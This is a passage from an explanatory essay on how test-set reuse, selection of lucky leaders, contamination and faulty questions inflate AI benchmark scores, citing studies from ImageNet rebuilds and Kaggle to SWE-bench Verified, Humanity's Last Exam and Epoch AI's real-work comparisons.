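Gencay demonstrated the failure with a trading strategy that had access to the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the data used for the search and 51.5 on later data, and it passed the correction for multiple trials with a confidence of 1.00. Testing on later data didn't expose the leak because that data contained it too. The problem has to be fixed in the data, for example by using questions written after the model's training data ends. Such controls are still uncommon in trading research. Zhang found 51 papers whose test period might overlap with the model's training data, and only one controlled for it.

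## How much of the reported progress in AI can selection explain?

The most direct evidence on test-set reuse dates from 2019, when researchers compared scores on heavily used test data with scores on fresh data. They studied image classifiers and prediction contests, so their results don't describe current language models. But the results show how much harm adaptive search did in practice, rather than how much it could do in the worst case.

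### Rebuilt test sets

By 2019, developers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Using the original image sources and labelling instructions, they assembled 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then rescored a wide range of existing models on them.

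Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The researchers estimated that the drop on ImageNet equaled about five years of progress.

Picking the luckiest model from a fixed list can't produce a drop this large. The original ImageNet test had 50,000 images, so the standard error of a typical model's score was about 0.2 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would gain about 0.6 points. But adaptive search could in principle explain the whole drop, since its worst-case rate, √(K/n), comes to 14 points for 1,000 models.

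Recht and colleagues doubted that adaptation to the old test images had caused the drop in accuracy on the new ones. Newer, higher-scoring models lost less than older ones. They should have lost the most if adaptation were the cause, because their developers had built on whatever scored well on the old images. AlexNet, an early neural network that scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet images, lost 12.5 points, while the best model lost 10.7. The order of the models barely changed, and each additional point on the old test went with about 1.1 additional points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

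The researchers' preferred explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. When they built the ImageNet set, they asked paid workers which images showed a given object, and recorded what share of the workers selected each image. They then made three test sets from the same pool of images, using different rules for this share. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test for the set that best matched the original, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the images that workers selected most often, so this detail of data cleaning had moved the average by about 14 points. Still, the researchers could not rule out that adaptation had caused about the same drop in every model, which would have left their ranking unchanged.

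### Kaggle competitions

Competitions on the platform Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, which determines the final result. The split is usually random, so neither part should be harder. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

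They found little overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the score, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points and as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but these had very small test sets or a non-random split. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gap was at most about one point in the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions. More of the gaps were statistically significant than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions, but with more than 100,000 test items even a tiny gap is significant.

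Overfitting does happen when contestants set out to raise their public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes the Higgs challenge, a Kaggle contest in particle physics with close to 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score, but finished eighth.

Roelofs and colleagues suggested using at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting. Many language-model benchmarks are much smaller. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has only 500 tasks, so the finding of little overfitting in Kaggle competitions is less reassuring there.

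### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that models make similar errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. The figure would have been 62% for models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors.

For two models with the average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement on 85% of images implies a correlation of about 0.6, which reduces the inflation in the selection formula by a little over a third. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models one could test on ImageNet and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of its model's true accuracy. The standard calculation gave about 257,000 models, and accounting for similarity gave about four times as many. Both figures are for models chosen in advance.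 Similarity can also help in an adaptive search, but the proof applies only if the models that the search might reach are similar enough.

Recht and colleagues offered two other explanations. Researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, because they build on models that set a record and ignore the rest. Standard training methods may also produce too narrow a range of models for anyone to find one that fits the test images by accident. Mania and colleagues expect several such explanations to be true at once. The three studies share most of their authors, but a separate team, Yadav and Bottou, made a new test set for MNIST and also found no overfitting.

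Moritz Hardt, who worked on two of the three studies, has since concluded that benchmarks are good at ranking models but bad at measuring their absolute performance. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

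Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models. Developers train these models on huge collections of web text, so outsiders don't know which models have seen material similar to the test. A weaker model may rank higher because it has "simply crammed better for the test". Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Many language benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

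### The winner as an outlier

A ranking can be right overall but wrong about first place. In *AI competitions don't produce useful models*, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner argues that the winner of a large contest is usually an outlier. Limiting each team to one submission doesn't help, because 100 teams with one model each have as many chances to get lucky as one team with 100 models. Oakden-Rayner cites a contest on collapsed lungs with 351 teams and about 3,200 test cases. The top two scores differed by 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Oakden-Rayner estimates that telling the two models apart would take 920,000 cases.

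Oakden-Rayner concedes that these statistics are only illustrative. They also don't account for all the teams being tested on the same cases, which makes small differences easier to detect. Oakden-Rayner goes too far in suggesting that the ImageNet records of the mid-2010s were "crowdsourced overfitting", since Recht and colleagues found that the later models were also better on new images. But their results support the essay's narrower point about winners. The first-placed model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the fourth-placed model came first. The two were only 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

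### Correcting the leader's score

Xu and colleagues estimated how much this luck affects language models' scores. On SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's 500, and ranked all 173 models on that draw. The model that comes first in a draw has usually been lucky, so its score there tends to be higher than its score on the whole benchmark. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws. Because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500, they multiplied the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, to estimate the inflation of the leading score on the full benchmark. They calculated a correction for every other rank in the same way.

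Each bootstrap draw used fewer tasks than the benchmark contains because an ordinary, full-size bootstrap treats the observed gaps between models as real. If two equally good models happen to score a point apart, the full-size draws center on that one-point gap and underestimate how much luck decided the models' order. Smaller draws add noise, which makes such accidental gaps matter less, but draws that are too small would also blur real differences.

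White's reality check tests whether any candidate truly beats a reference model, whereas Xu and colleagues correct the score itself and need no reference model. A model that scores 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified would easily pass the reality check against a reference model that scores 50%, but its score could still be a percentage point too high.

Xu and colleagues also grouped models whose order the data could not settle. For each model, they found a range of ranks that covered at least 80% of the draws. Going down the leaderboard, they put models in the same tier as long as all their ranges had at least one rank in common. These are their results for six of the 14 benchmarks:

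| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Correction (points) | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.1 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.5 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.9 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.5 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.1 | 2 |

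Across all 14 benchmarks, the correction to the leading model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. The two benchmarks with corrections above three points had only 50 tasks each. On 12 of the 14, at least two models shared the top tier.

The SWE-bench Verified results come from a February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard. Two models were tied for the lead, and each came first in about 30% of the draws, while the model in third place came first in 26%. The top tier grew from 13 models to 24 when the ranges covered 95% of the draws instead of 80%. The draws contained fewer tasks than the benchmark, so these figures may make the order look somewhat less settled than it is.

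Developers broke the record on SWE-bench Verified 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points, but they weren't necessarily luck. The estimate applies to the leaders in February 2026. Each earlier record was probably inflated too, so much of the inflation cancels out in the difference between consecutive records.

Luck alone can produce a run of records. If 173 equally good models with independent scores appeared one after another, we would expect four or five new records after the first model. Together they would raise the top score by only about five points, and by less if the scores were correlated. A series of records is therefore weak evidence of progress unless the total rise is large.

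In the split-half test described earlier, Xu and colleagues' correction removed most of the error in the leader's score and about half of the error for second to fifth place. In simulations with known true scores, based on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the leader's average inflation from 1.41 to 0.21 points.

The correction can also be too large. In a simulation of two models whose true scores were ten points apart, selection inflated the winner's score by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. The method treats each model's answers as fixed, so it doesn't account for variation between runs. Xu and colleagues also exclude contamination, adaptive submissions and selective reporting. If a developer privately tested 27 variants and submitted one, the calculation omits the other 26, so the published score may be inflated by more than the method estimates.

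### A rise of 66 points

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of difficult questions from dozens of academic fields. The best score in the paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), was 8%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the number of questions at 2,500 and states that all reported scores were still below 30% in September 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026.

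With 2,500 questions, a score of 74.2% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would score 3.24 standard errors, or 2.8 points, above its true accuracy by chance, which is about 4% of the 66-point rise. With a million such models, the gain would still be only 4.3 points. Picking the luckiest model from a fixed list therefore explains almost none of the increase.

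The two scores are not strictly comparable, however. The early models answered without tools, so part of the rise reflects tool use rather than knowledge. The starting score was also low partly because the benchmark's makers had removed questions that leading models of the time could answer. They cautioned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Faulty questions affect scores more than luck does. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected errors in the benchmark and rescored several models. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% on the full set, and from 19.0% to 48.9% on the revised questions. The errors had lowered its score on the full set by 7.8 points, more than twice the 2.8 points that luck could add.

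Contamination could in principle have a much larger effect. A model that can really answer 8% of the questions would score 74.2% if it had memorized the answers to about 72% of the rest. A leak on that scale is possible for a public benchmark, and a model with web search might find leaked answers during the test. Humanity's Last Exam kept a private set of questions to detect this kind of overfitting. A model that had only memorized answers to the public questions would do much worse on the private ones.

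A private test set wouldn't show whether a developer had tuned a model to the style of the benchmark. Practice on thousands of similar exam questions can improve a model's answers to new questions of the same kind without improving its other work as much. The higher score then overstates what the model can do elsewhere, even though it isn't due to luck or memorization.

### From test questions to work

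The research group Epoch AI compared models on tasks that its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to human work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is. For instance, benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark.

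In the November follow-up *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the work tasks. In October, GPT-6 Astra had ranked above Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, but both averaged 65% on the work tasks.

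The work test is itself a small sample, with 11 tasks in the October version, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Going from complete failure to complete success on a single task therefore raises the average by nine points. The 17-point gap is only a rough measure of how much better one model is than the other, but it does illustrate that models tied on benchmarks can still differ on a particular job.

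Models have also improved on work that people judge directly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with that of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. The best AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Better software around the models contributed to the increase, and 15.8% is still far below the scores leading models get on exam questions.

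Some achievements don't depend on a benchmark score. In pre-release testing, Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a form a computer can check. Anthropic chose which achievements to announce, but selecting a computer-checked proof from many attempts doesn't affect whether it is correct.
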